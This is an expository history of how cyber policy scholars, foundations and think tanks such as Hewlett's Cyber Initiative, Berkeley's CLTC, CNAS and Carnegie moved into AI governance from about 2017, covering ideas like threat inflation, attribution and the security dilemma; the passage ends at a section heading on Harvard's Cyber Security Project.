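# How Cyber Policy Scholars and Institutions Moved into AI Governance

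## What cyber policy was, and which ideas its specialists held

Cyber policy is the study and making of rules, strategy and diplomacy for the security of computer networks. Unlike engineers who build secure systems, cyber policy specialists ask what a government should do after a foreign state breaks into a network, who should pay to protect power grids and banks, and whether an intrusion could start a war. AI governance covers the laws, institutions, norms (shared expectations, usually without legal force) and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence, along with research on them. From about 2017, some cyber policy specialists and some of the organizations they worked for began working on AI. They founded research programs, advised governments, held AI posts in the White House and joined AI companies. They also brought a framing (a view of what kind of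 problem they were dealing with) that they had formed in arguments about hackers, spies and war.

### The people in the field

In 2000, President Clinton held a White House conference on cybersecurity and announced $2 billion in federal funding. Officials then thought of hackers mostly as teenagers working alone. Twelve years later, Kelly and Hunker's *Cyber Policy* found the goals of US policy almost unchanged: research, safer federal systems, cooperation among police forces, and voluntary partnerships with the companies that ran critical infrastructure. The attackers, however, now included organized criminals and, increasingly, states. Kelly and Hunker doubted that the government could make effective policy, because private firms owned most of the networks, and business groups, libertarians, privacy advocates and technical purists resisted regulation.

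The national security agencies grew anyway. The Pentagon created US Cyber Command in 2010, and the command built 133 teams in its first decade, according to *Ten Years In* (Schneider, Goldman and Warner, 2020). The White House had a cybersecurity coordinator on the National Security Council. From 2013, the Director of National Intelligence ranked cyber risks as the biggest threat to the country.

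Cyber policy scholars came from several disciplines. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) cites a fair cross-section of them: lawyers who asked when a cyber attack counts as a use of force, computer scientists who studied how to trace an attacker, and analysts at think tanks such as RAND and the Atlantic Council. Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan worked in the Department of War Studies at King's College London. Buchanan earned his doctorate there and then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Harvard's Belfer Center, according to the Wilson Center's biography, *Ben Buchanan*. He later worked on AI in the White House. The Hewlett Foundation paid for many of the field's university programs.

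People from these groups served together on commissions. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington convened the best known one in 2008 to advise the next president. Two members of Congress chaired it, and its members were industry representatives, security consultants, academics and former officials.

Scholars disagreed about how new cyber conflict was. In *Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), the political scientist Jon Lindsay sorted them into technologists and skeptics. Technologists thought computer networks had changed conflict so much that existing theories of international relations no longer fit. Skeptics saw cyber conflict as espionage and covert action with new tools. Lucas Kello, a technologist, argued in a 2013 article that a cyber attack could fall short of war and still do serious harm, and that nobody knew how deterrence or collective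 defense applied to it. The Belfer Center published a summary of the article.

### Threat assessment and threat inflation

Rid argued the skeptics' case in a 2012 article, "Cyber War Will Not Take Place". He defined an act of war as potentially lethal, a means of forcing an opponent to do something, and political in purpose. No known cyber attack met all three conditions, so he classed past attacks as sabotage, espionage and subversion. Stone objected in "Cyber War Will Take Place" that the lack of bloodshed does not settle whether cyber attacks can be acts of war, because force, violence and lethality are distinct and a theory of war has to account for how they relate.

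Cyber policy also required threat assessment, which meant judging how likely a serious attack was and how much damage it would do. Outsiders could seldom check these judgments because governments classified most of the evidence. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb*, Brito and Watkins (2011) accused officials, contractors and journalists of threat inflation, which means stirring up more concern about a danger than "a disinterested analysis would justify". They compared this to the case for invading Iraq, which also rested on intelligence that the public could not inspect. They also saw a "cyber-industrial complex" forming, in which the companies that sold security to the government helped create the demand for it.

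Brito and Watkins examined the public evidence. The CSIS commission had warned that outsiders probed Defense Department computers hundreds of thousands of times a day. They answered that a probe is like trying a doorknob to see if it is locked, and that any amateur can do it. Another official put the daily figure at 360 million, which suggests that people were counting probes loosely. In their bestseller *Cyber War*, Richard Clarke, a former presidential adviser, and Robert Knake had described an attack that would crash trains, release chlorine gas and black out the country within fifteen minutes. Most of the book's verifiable evidence concerned denial-of-service attacks, such as those on Estonia in 2007, which flood a website with requests until it stops responding. Clarke and Knake also blamed hackers for a 2007 blackout in Brazil. The utility, the grid operator and the regulator each investigated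 and found that soot and dust on the transmission lines' insulators had caused it.

The critique is narrower than its title suggests. Brito and Watkins accepted that criminals and states posed real risks to networks. They cited Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear program, as the kind of evidence the public should ask for, because independent analysts had analyzed its code. *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, a reply from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), rejected their conclusions. Because attackers and victims both keep secrets, a shortage of public proof is only weak evidence that a danger is small. But Brito and Watkins did show that the demand for regulation went beyond what its advocates could support with public evidence.

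By 2018 some of the skeptics had begun counting incidents. Stevens's *Global Cybersecurity* (2018) introduced a special issue in which Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness explained how they had stopped worrying about "cyber doom" and started collecting data.

### Attribution

Attribution means working out who carried out a cyber operation. Rid and Buchanan argued that it comes in degrees and that investigators work on three levels at once. Most writers in the early 2010s instead treated it as a technical problem with two possible outcomes, in which investigators either traced the operation to a culprit or got no further than a forged address.

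At the tactical level, forensic specialists establish how the intruders got in and what code they used. At the operational level, analysts combine those findings with other intelligence to describe the structure of the attack and the profile of the attacker. At the strategic level, officials decide who was responsible and why, and how to respond. Uncertainty tends to grow from the tactical level to the strategic, because specialists may be able to tell from a log file how an intruder entered, but officials can only hypothesize about the motive. Politics also affects attribution, because the number of people a government assigns to a case depends largely on the damage. The article therefore argues that "attribution is what states make of it".

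Rid and Buchanan counted communication as part of attributing an attack, because an agency can correctly identify the culprit and still fail to persuade the people whose support it needs. After hackers destroyed data at Sony Pictures in 2014, the US government blamed North Korea, but outside experts doubted the accusation until the FBI supplied more evidence.

Strategists cared so much about attribution because of deterrence, which means preventing an act either by threatening to punish it (deterrence by punishment) or by making it unlikely to succeed (deterrence by denial). Only the first requires identifying the attacker, because a well-defended network is hard for anyone to breach. Specialists disagreed about whether either kind worked against hackers.

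### The offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance describes whether a given technology makes attacking or defending easier and cheaper. Historians use the idea to explain the outbreak of the First World War, when general staffs believed that whoever struck first would win. Most officials and many scholars similarly thought that computer networks favored the attacker. An intruder needs only one flaw while the defender has to find them all, distance offers little protection, and many old systems run software that the manufacturer no longer fixes.

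Rebecca Slayton, a historian of technology at Cornell, tested that belief on Stuxnet. Her paper *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* makes three corrections to the usual analysis. Analysts have to count what an operation is worth to each side as well as what it costs. The skill of the organizations involved also matters a great deal, because what looks like the attacker's advantage may be the defender's bad management. And the attacker's advantage shrinks when the target is machinery rather than information. A Belfer Center brief on the study reports her estimate that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and that it achieved relatively little.

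Stuxnet is a single, unusually elaborate case, so it cannot show that defenders generally have the upper hand, and Slayton did not claim that it did. She concluded that the balance between offense and defense exists only between particular opponents, so "cyberspace favors the offense" is not a meaningful statement. Her explanation for the statement's popularity was close to Brito and Watkins's argument. She said that officials who called offense dominant were often asking for more money and authority to conduct offensive operations.

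### The security dilemma and Buchanan's book

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel threatened, and the other's response leaves both less safe. John Herz described the problem in the 1950s. Robert Jervis developed the idea in 1978, adding that the dilemma is most dangerous when attackers have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

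Buchanan (2017), in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, argued that computer networks meet both conditions. His case has three parts.

He began with how long attackers need to prepare. A useful attack on a well-guarded or unusual system takes months or years of preparation, though popular accounts described cyber attacks as happening at the speed of light. The intruders must get in, learn how the network works, and stay hidden. A government that wants the option of disabling an enemy's air defenses in a future war therefore has a reason to enter the network in peacetime, whether or not it intends to attack.

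Defenders also have reasons to break into other networks. Buchanan relied on an example from documents that Edward Snowden had leaked. In the 2000s, Chinese hackers were stealing secrets from American networks, and defenders at the National Security Agency (NSA) asked the agency's own hackers for help. The NSA hackers broke into five of the computers the Chinese group was using and found source code, new tools and a list of future targets, including biographies of senior White House officials. The NSA could use such intelligence to program its defenses in advance. Its defenders once blocked an attempted intrusion against four of the country's most senior military leaders, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

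If Chinese technicians had found the Americans in those five computers, they could have seen that someone had access, but access looks much the same whether the intruder wants to spy, protect a network at home or prepare an attack. The difference lies mainly in the intruder's intentions, and an intruder who came to spy can often use the same access to attack later. A cautious government will assume the worst and may respond with intrusions of its own or, in a crisis, with something more drastic.

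States expect one another to spy, so governments do it all the time, even where discovery would badly frighten the victim. By contrast, stationing soldiers inside a rival's borders to watch for an invasion might improve a country's defenses, but everyone would call that an invasion too.

Buchanan also explained why the usual remedies for a security dilemma did not work in cyber policy. Arms control agreements and declarations of restraint had little effect, and governments had not settled what counted as normal behavior in networks, as they eventually had with nuclear weapons. He proposed better basic defenses, more trust between the strongest states, and gestures that required a government to give something up, such as disclosing software flaws it had been saving for its own operations.

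The reviewers gathered by Nye and colleagues admired Buchanan's account of how hacking works but disputed his conclusions. Lindsay accepted the first two parts of Buchanan's argument but called the step from mutual spying to escalation a logical leap. States that had suffered serious intrusions had imposed sanctions, retaliated quietly or done nothing. In wargames that Jacquelyn Schneider ran with American officials and officers, players held back from cyber operations early in a crisis because these seemed too provocative, and later because bombs and missiles seemed more effective. Hacking might even serve as a safety valve by letting rivals compete without shooting.

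Slayton thought the definition was too narrow. The United States and Israel sabotaged Iran's centrifuges for reasons other than protecting their own computers, and Chinese industrial spies sought profit and military advantage. Nina Kollars, the third reviewer, noted that non-state actors were missing. In 2016 the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked cameras and video recorders, cut off thousands of companies in one of the largest denial-of-service attacks on record, and a security journalist traced it to a fight over customers who played Minecraft.

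In his reply, Buchanan conceded that no state had yet answered a cyber attack with a military strike. He also denied having claimed that attackers hold a general advantage. He wrote that it is enough for leaders to believe in such an advantage, and he could quote presidents and generals who did. As evidence that leaders misread intrusions, he cited a series of computer break-ins at the American military in 1998. Top officials feared that Saddam Hussein was preparing a crippling attack, but the intruders were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old who had done it for fun.

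That episode supports Buchanan on misreading, since the officials were badly wrong, and Lindsay on escalation, since no war followed. The documents bear out the claim that states enter foreign networks early and partly for defense. The idea that discovering such an intrusion would push a crisis into war was still a conjecture in 2017, though a serious one.

### AI governance around 2015 to 2017

AI governance was a much smaller field at the time, and different people worked in it. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, had published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and small groups there and at a few other institutes studied the risks from machines more capable than people, often funded by donors who shared their concern. Diplomats and campaigners had begun to discuss autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva. Other researchers worked on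 bias, privacy and jobs. The Obama White House's October 2016 report on the future of AI dealt mostly with research, regulation, fairness and the workforce, and covered cybersecurity and weapons in a short section near the end. Few people studied full-time what AI as a whole meant for national security. Officials who wanted advice on that question in 2017 had reason to turn to specialists who already knew how to explain a digital technology to generals and members of Congress, and many of those specialists worked on cyber policy.

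### Three tests for influence

By the late 2010s, many people were writing about AI and rivalry between states, and a former cyber specialist who joined them did not necessarily change the others' views. Cyber policy's influence is therefore easy to overstate. Three questions help to identify the cases where it made a difference.

The easiest thing to check is whether a person or organization worked on cyber policy first, as Buchanan clearly did. But earlier work on cyber policy shows only that they had the chance to bring ideas from it into AI governance. People change their minds when they change subjects, and some are hired for their contacts or their knowledge of government.

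*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reuses a concept from cyber policy. It reviews the older literature, then examines how AI might shift the balance toward attackers or defenders. This reuse is hardly surprising, since the paper is still about hacking. Reuse is more significant when an author applies a cyber policy concept to another subject, such as the training of a large AI model or competition between two countries' laboratories.

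The hardest test for an idea to pass is whether it could as easily have come from outside cyber policy, because the field had borrowed so much of its own vocabulary. The security dilemma and the offense-defense balance were decades old when scholars applied them to networks, and deterrence had been the central concept of nuclear strategy. An author who warns of an AI arms race may never have read anything about hacking. Specialists on China had their own reasons for wanting to keep advanced technology from the Chinese military, and philanthropists concerned with AI risk feared that competing developers would neglect safety. Cyber policy is a more likely source of the idea that a state may break into a rival's systems to defend itself, and that the rival, on finding the intruder, cannot tell whether it is there to spy or to sabotage.

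## Cyber programs at universities and think tanks, and the foundation that paid for many of them

For ten years, the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation paid for much of the cyber policy research that Americans did outside government and industry. The California foundation, set up by a co-founder of Hewlett-Packard and his wife, opened its Cyber Initiative in 2014 and closed it in 2023. Several of its grantees began working on AI during that decade. Most of them started years before the Hewlett money ran out, so the need to replace it probably doesn't explain why they did.

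### The Cyber Initiative

In March 2014 three Hewlett officials asked the foundation's board for $4 million a year over five years. Their paper, *A Proposed Cyber Initiative* (Garcia, Steinbach and Kramer 2014), described three problems in the field. First, intelligence officials, engineers, academics and activists rarely dealt with one another and did not share a name for the subject. Officials called it "cybersecurity", technical experts "computer security" and most companies "infosec". Second, leading thinkers were scarce, and most of the people Hewlett interviewed could name only one or two experts worth consulting. Third, the subject was too technical for the public and most policymakers to understand.

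Governments and companies had plenty of money for cybersecurity. The Defense Department reportedly planned to spend $23 billion on it from 2014 to 2019. But hardly anyone paid independent experts to think about long-term policy. The few think tanks that worked on the subject got most of their funding for it from companies, so they tended to study how government action would affect business, and critics could dismiss the results as biased.

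Hewlett took the money from its Nuclear Security Initiative, which was due to end that year. The memo called the two programs unrelated, though nuclear strategy had come up in the interviews. One interviewee compared cyber policy to nuclear security as it was before Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped develop deterrence theory. Others worried that defense officials were applying the nuclear framework to computer networks without considering how poorly it fit.

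The board approved the request. *Hewlett Grants $45 Million to Berkeley, MIT, Stanford for Cyber Security Policy Work* (Schaffhauser, 2014) reported that the foundation gave another $45 million in November 2014. Berkeley, MIT and Stanford shared it equally. According to the Hewlett Foundation, MIT would work on measurements and models for policymakers, Stanford would study how to govern networks and make them trustworthy, and Berkeley would examine how cybersecurity might change over the long run.

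Two years later these university grants made up about 70 percent of the initiative's grantmaking, and nobody could yet say what they had achieved. The Hewlett Foundation's *Evaluation of Network Building* (2016) drew on confidential interviews with more than thirty people, about half of them grantees. It found that mid-sized grants had generally done better. For example, a $380,000 grant to Harvard's Berkman center produced "Don't Panic", an influential report on encryption. Former policymakers said they had almost no time to read outside research and relied on experts they already knew.

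The interviewees thought more highly of fellowships, which put technical people inside government. Hewlett paid for Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student, to spend 18 months in the enforcement division of the Federal Communications Commission. In 2024 Mayer became the Justice Department's first chief AI officer. One career proves little about the program as a whole, but his is consistent with the interviewees' view that people had more influence than papers.

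The same evaluation found that Washington conservatives saw the network as left-leaning. Hewlett renewed the initiative in 2017 with about $50 million more, according to Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats*. It also changed how it funded think tanks, moving from small grants to many of them to larger, longer and more flexible grants to a few "anchor" institutions. Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) lists the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the free-market R Street Institute, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the CyberPeace Institute in Geneva as anchors. CSET and the CyberPeace Institute opened in 2019, so Hewlett must have chosen its anchors over several years. Its grants to CSET included money for the center's project on cybersecurity and AI.

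At the renewal, the Hewlett Foundation expected to spend a little over $132 million in all. It spent $163.6 million, including $157 million in 344 grants and $6.6 million in contracts for consultants and other direct help.

Grantees could use much of this money for AI because many of Hewlett's grants were unrestricted and it defined cyber policy to include internet governance, surveillance and privacy as well as network security. Its staff already thought of AI as part of the subject. In 2018, when Roya Pakzad asked Eli Sugarman, who ran the Cyber Initiative, how people used AI in cybersecurity, he said that AI would change the world in many ways, then discussed the difficulty of spotting intruders in a network. The 2023 evaluation's executive summary also includes AI in cyber policy, mentioning it once as an example of the "emerging cyber developments" that researchers at the funded think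 tanks investigated before some of them took government jobs.

### Berkeley

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) at Berkeley opened with $15 million from Hewlett, and its founders defined security broadly enough to include AI from the start. In 2016 the center's *Cybersecurity Futures 2020* predicted that the meaning of "cybersecurity" would widen, much as "national security" had widened after the Cold War from nuclear deterrence to include the economy and the environment. More than 100 people helped with the report. Graduate students wrote the first drafts under the guidance of Steven Weber, a political scientist, Jesse Goldhammer, an associate dean, and Betsy Cooper, the center's executive director.

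One of its five scenarios, "Omega", was effectively about AI, though it did not use the term. In it, data scientists learn to predict what a particular person will do, when and where, and then to manipulate that behavior. Some people in the scenario regard this as the last algorithm, the one that completes humanity's handover of power to its technology. Attackers begin to target people rather than infrastructure, and the usual defenses fail. The danger comes from what software can do to individuals. The scenario does not involve two governments racing to build the best system, which later became the standard picture in Washington.

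The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC) launched its AI Security Initiative around 2018, according to its *An Eye on the Future 2023 Annual Report*. Jessica Cussins Newman, who led the initiative, also worked on AI policy for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. Her foraus biography, *Jessica Cussins Newman*, lists earlier posts in science and technology studies, forecasting and the social effects of genetics, but none in cyber policy.

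Newman's first large report for the initiative, "Toward AI Security", appeared in February 2019 and compared the AI strategies of ten countries. It examined how well AI systems would withstand attack and error, and how societies would cope when those systems failed. Digital Watch's *UC Berkeley, Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity* describes a research program covering flaws in AI systems, automated cyberattacks, disinformation and new forms of warfare.

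The group then concentrated on standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency, had published a voluntary framework in 2014 to help companies manage cybersecurity risks, and in January 2023 it published one for AI. Newman wrote a companion guide to the AI framework, and a team under Anthony Barrett wrote another for developers of large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Barrett, a co-founder of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, also came from research on extreme risks. But the method was familiar from cyber policy. An agency and outside experts write down good practice, companies adopt it voluntarily, and buyers and regulators gradually come to expect it.

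Donors concerned with AI risk paid for part of this work. CITRIS (2022), a University of California research center, announced that it would run an AI Policy Hub with CLTC to train graduate students. Future of Life Institute's *University of California at Berkeley* records a $600,000 grant for the Hub. According to CITRIS's *Celebrating scholarship from the AI Policy Hub*, 18 fellows took part in three yearly groups. Andrew Reddie, a former faculty co-director of CLTC, started a separate Berkeley lab on military technology and existential threats. Founders Pledge's *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab* reports $1.86 million in seed funding from the charity for that lab.

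By 2026 the initiative had a new director, Nada Madkour, and had taken up the subject of AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own. In February 2026 it published a 67-page guide to managing their risks. PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026) summarizes the guide's argument that existing frameworks evaluate a model in isolation, while an agent can set its own intermediate goals and make decisions that nobody reviewed in advance.

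### Stanford and MIT

Several groups at Stanford took up AI separately. The university used its Hewlett grant for a campus-wide Cyber Initiative and in 2019 opened a Cyber Policy Center. Andrew Grotto, a former senior director for cybersecurity policy at the National Security Council, ran the center's program on geopolitics and technology. In 2021 he and Jim Dempsey, a lawyer, published a working paper that applied a cyber policy practice to vulnerabilities in AI systems.

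In vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in software tells the manufacturer privately, the manufacturer repairs it, and the public learns of it afterwards. Grotto and Dempsey proposed similar arrangements for machine learning. They acknowledged that AI systems have weaknesses of their own. An attacker can plant misleading examples in the training data, or alter an image slightly so that the system misreads it. A programmer can often repair ordinary software by changing a few lines, but a model may need retraining and may still be open to the same kind of attack afterwards. Grotto and Dempsey asked agencies to cover AI in their cybersecurity rules and security in their AI rules.

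Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, founded the Stanford Internet Observatory at the same center to study the abuse of online platforms. In December 2023 the Observatory's technologist, David Thiel, reported finding more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public collection of links to billions of pictures that developers had used to train image generators. He compared the images' fingerprints with databases of known abuse material, a technique that platform safety teams already used. Stanford cut back the Observatory the following year, after lawsuits and congressional inquiries into its work on election rumors.

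A third group worked at the Hoover Institution, a think tank on the Stanford campus. Herbert Lin, a longtime cyber policy researcher, and Amy Zegart, a political scientist who had organized cyber "boot camps" for congressional staff, helped create the Stanford Emerging Technology Review, a regular briefing for policymakers on AI and other technologies. In February 2026 Hewlett gave $2.5 million to Hoover's Tech Futures Lab, according to a press release that Content Engine reposted. In the release, Zegart complained that fear, herd thinking and guesswork drove too much of the debate about technology risk. Critics had made similar complaints about cyber policy fifteen years earlier. Stanford had opened an institute for human-centered AI in 2019, led by a computer scientist and a philosopher, so the university's cyber specialists were never its main voice on AI policy.

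Daniel Weitzner, who had worked on internet policy in the Obama White House, ran MIT's program. It began as the Cybersecurity Policy Initiative and became the Internet Policy Research Initiative, the name the Hewlett Foundation's *Building the cyber policy talent pipeline* uses when listing the grant. Weitzner co-wrote "Keys Under Doormats", a 2015 paper in which leading computer scientists argued that no one could give the police a way into encrypted messages without also helping criminals. Hewlett's interviewees called the paper highly successful, though it had barely reached conservative policymakers.

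The initiative's first prominent work on AI was diplomatic. In January 2019 it helped host an AI Policy Congress at MIT. Experts from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, met there the same week to draft principles for AI, which the OECD's members adopted that May. The principles include fairness, transparency and accountability, and also that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle. Weitzner's group had long worked on privacy and internet governance, and that background shaped its AI work more than any theory of cyber conflict did.

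### DigiChina and China's AI plan

The most widely read AI document to come out of a cyber program was an English translation of China's "New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan", which the State Council published on July 20, 2017. Within two weeks, DigiChina, a small project at New America's cybersecurity program in Washington, published the full translation and an analysis online. Hewlett's 2014 memo had listed New America among possible grantees.

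The four translators were Graham Webster, who studied US-China relations at Yale Law School; Rogier Creemers, who studied Chinese internet law at Leiden University; Paul Triolo, who followed Chinese technology policy for a consulting firm; and Elsa Kania, who studied the Chinese military. All four read Chinese policy documents as part of their work, and DigiChina had started with the rules China was writing for data and networks, especially its 2017 cybersecurity law. The AI plan came from the same government and raised similar questions, so they could start on it immediately. Another group, the Foundation for Law and International Affairs, published an English version at about the same time.

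Under the plan, China's AI industry was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, some of its technologies were to lead the world by 2025, and China was to be the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. The army and civilian industry were also to share their work. Much of the plan concerned schools, hospitals, courts and local industry, and it called for laws, ethical standards and ways to assess the safety of AI systems.

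American writers mostly quoted the plan's dates. Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company, said at a meeting in Washington that November that China would catch up by 2020, pull ahead by 2025 and dominate AI industries by 2030. He said the Chinese government had announced this, but he overstated the plan, which set goals and spoke of leading in some technologies by 2025. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee compared the plan to President Kennedy's speech about landing on the moon.

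Others, such as Gregory Allen, read the plan more closely. His "Understanding China's AI Strategy" (2019) treated it as one of the two central documents of Chinese AI policy and also drew on conversations in China, where he found officials who feared that an AI arms race could cause accidents. The translation gave alarmed and cautious readers the same text to argue over. It also gave congressional aides an official source to quote for the idea of a contest with China, which predated the translation and which the plan itself had done a good deal to encourage.

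By the tests for cyber policy's influence, DigiChina drew heavily on the field's institutions but little on its ideas. A cyber program hosted the work, but the translators relied on their knowledge of Chinese and of China's government, and nothing in the plan depends on theories about hacking. The project later moved to Stanford's Cyber Policy Center. In 2023 it translated China's draft rules for generative AI, and Helen Toner of CSET was one of the translators.

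### The Center for a New American Security, Carnegie and the Institute for Security and Technology

Schmidt was speaking at an event of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank with close ties to the Pentagon. In 2011 CNAS had published one of the larger early studies of cyber policy, the two-volume *America's Cyber Future*. The study's co-chairs included Mike McConnell, a former director of national intelligence, and Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist. Hewlett gave CNAS a cyber grant in 2014, and in 2017 the think tank opened an initiative on AI and global security. Judging by this record, CNAS might seem to have simply moved from cyber to AI.

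The staff's expertise, however, came almost entirely from the study of weapons and of the Chinese military. Paul Scharre, who led the AI work, was a former Army Ranger who had headed the Pentagon group that drafted its 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, and had since written about military robots at CNAS. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary who had pushed the armed forces to adopt AI, joined him. Kania, the DigiChina translator, wrote the initiative's first major report, "Battlefield Singularity", published in November 2017. It described how Chinese officers expected AI to speed up combat until human commanders could no longer keep up, and how they hoped to use the change to overtake the United States.

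CNAS (2018) published a primer for policymakers with a similar emphasis. It acknowledged fears about killer machines and lost jobs, predicted large benefits for medicine and the economy, and then turned to international security and military power.

Cyber ideas had more influence on a report that CNAS helped to produce with researchers from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) examined how criminals and governments might use AI to attack computers, people and political life. It recommended that AI researchers learn from fields with more experience of technologies that can help or harm, with computer security as the leading example. It suggested using "red teams", who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and reporting the flaws they found confidentially. Oxford's Future of Humanity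 Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk led the project, so in this case researchers worried about AI went to cyber specialists for methods, and the specialists did not have to change fields.

CNAS has since become one of the main sources of research on AI competition. In June 2025 it estimated that smugglers had taken between ten thousand and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in the previous year. It also ran a project on AI safety and stability, which it later renamed.

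The Carnegie Endowment had more cyber specialists to draw on. Katherine Charlet, who had run cyber policy at the Pentagon, became the first director of its technology program. In August 2019 she, Steven Weber of Berkeley's CLTC and four others published a paper on the "value chain" of machine learning, which runs from collecting and preparing data to training a model and selling a product. They asked which countries would do the profitable steps and which would only supply the data. This question about trade and development reflects Weber's earlier work on economics more than Charlet's on cyber conflict.

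Another Carnegie paper was closer to ordinary cyber policy work. In 2020, Jon Bateman, a former Pentagon official who had worked on cyber strategy, published a study of deepfakes, convincing fake recordings made with AI, in Carnegie's series on cybersecurity and the financial system. He examined ten ways that criminals might use them, from cloning an executive's voice to spreading a fake video that starts a run on a bank. He concluded that deepfakes could badly hurt particular people and companies but were unlikely to threaten the stability of a healthy financial system. Cyber policy's skeptics had long asked for threat assessments like this one, which judged each scenario separately and reached an undramatic conclusion.

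In 2025 Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, was one of three leaders of a panel that advised California's governor on the most capable AI models. The panel recommended that companies report serious incidents and that the law protect outsiders who test AI systems in good faith, a protection security researchers had long sought for their own work. That September, the legislature passed a law on AI transparency and incident reporting.

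The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), in the San Francisco Bay Area, worked on AI before it became well known for cyber policy. Philip Reiner, a former National Security Council official, founded it under the name Technology for Global Security. In 2018, the institute and a center at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, held meetings on whether AI could upset the balance between nuclear powers. IST became prominent in 2021 through its Ransomware Task Force, which brought companies and governments together to combat criminals who lock victims' files and demand payment. The Hewlett Foundation's *Institute for Security and Technology* records a two-year, $1 million grant to IST in June 2022, classed as support for a core institution. In *The Hewlett Foundation Cyber Initiative Renews Commitment* (2022), IST welcomed the grant as money to expand its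 work on emerging security risks.

IST's earliest AI work was on nuclear strategy, before it had a reputation in cyber. It later applied cyber ideas to AI more directly. In 2024 it published a study of how AI would shift the balance between attackers and defenders in cybersecurity, and in 2025 a guide to AI compliance that recommended precautions for each stage of a system's development.

### Whether the end of Hewlett's money pushed them toward AI

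CNAS opened its AI initiative and DigiChina translated the Chinese plan in 2017, the year Hewlett renewed its program with more money. Berkeley's group and IST's predecessor started on AI around 2018, and MIT and Carnegie had done so by 2019. Hewlett was still making large, flexible grants then, and the secure budgets probably made the move easier. Some grantees may still have looked for other subjects early, because they knew Hewlett had planned from the beginning to leave the field.

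Money better explains how the AI work grew after 2021. The Future of Life Institute paid for Berkeley's fellows in 2022, and a year later it was among CLTC's funders, along with the Omidyar Network and others. But officials suddenly wanted advice about AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so an institute that expanded its AI work in 2023 might have been responding to that demand or replacing Hewlett's grants. Berkeley's experience also shows that money for cyber policy was still available. In 2023 Google pledged more than $20 million for clinics in which students help hospitals, charities and towns with their computer security, and Hewlett added to CLTC's reserves before leaving.

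Informing Change expected the university programs to last but could not tell whether the think tanks had enough money to survive without Hewlett. Some interviewees thought Hewlett was partly responsible for the think tanks' uncertain funding, because other donors saw its large early grants and concluded that their own money wasn't needed. Hewlett and two other philanthropies had organized a letter asking donors to give more to cybersecurity, according to R Street Institute's *A push for cybersecurity philanthropic giving launches*. Thirty organizations and individuals signed the letter, including some that stood to benefit from more giving.

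The Hewlett Foundation's *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative* calls the program indispensable to the field but concedes that it is hard to tell whether the grants created interest in cyber policy or benefited from interest that was already growing. The same difficulty applies to any claim that Hewlett's money built AI governance. The grants paid the salaries of some people who later worked on AI, but most of the leading AI specialists at these institutions had trained in fields other than cyber policy.

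The Hewlett Foundation started Verify, an annual meeting for journalists and cyber experts, and handed much of the organizing to the Aspen Institute. According to the foundation's *Navigating the future* (2024), AI and the continuing intrusions into American companies and infrastructure dominated the spring 2024 meeting, and the 90 guests included executives from OpenAI and Anthropic. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND and founder of CSET, told the meeting that making a large pox virus from scratch would once have cost close to a billion dollars and now cost less than $100,000, while vaccines had become three times as expensive to develop. He called this a worsening asymmetry between offense and defense. The phrase would have been familiar to cyber specialists, but Matheny had started in biosecurity, in 2002, and did not need to get it from them.

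Two years later, in July 2026, Hewlett returned to the field by announcing a five-year, $100 million program on the security of AI, biotechnology and quantum computing (Hewlett Foundation, 2026). The program averages about $20 million a year, compared with about $16 million for the Cyber Initiative. Sugarman is running the new program while it gets started. The first of its three priorities extends cyber policy's oldest concern, the protection of power grids, water systems and hospitals, to attacks that use AI. The others are international rules for emerging technologies and weaknesses in those technologies.

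The early grants went partly to familiar institutions, including Stanford's Hoover Institution and Vanderbilt University's Institute of National Security, whose founding director, Paul Nakasone, had led the National Security Agency and Cyber Command. Hewlett also funded work well outside cyber policy. UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks* announces a grant to the biologist and data scientist Stephen Turner and his colleagues, who will examine whether an AI model's scores on biology tests show how much it could help someone in a real laboratory.

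## Harvard's Cyber Security Project and machine learning, 2017 to 2018

The Cyber Security Project at Harvard's Belfer Center began its work on AI with a paper published on June 26, 2017, about a month before China released its AI plan. Over the next ten months, the project started an AI initiative and brought technology executives to Harvard to talk about machine learning, and one of its fellows testified on AI before Congress. The project's early AI papers and events show how much its staff drew on their background in cyber policy.

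### A guide for generalists

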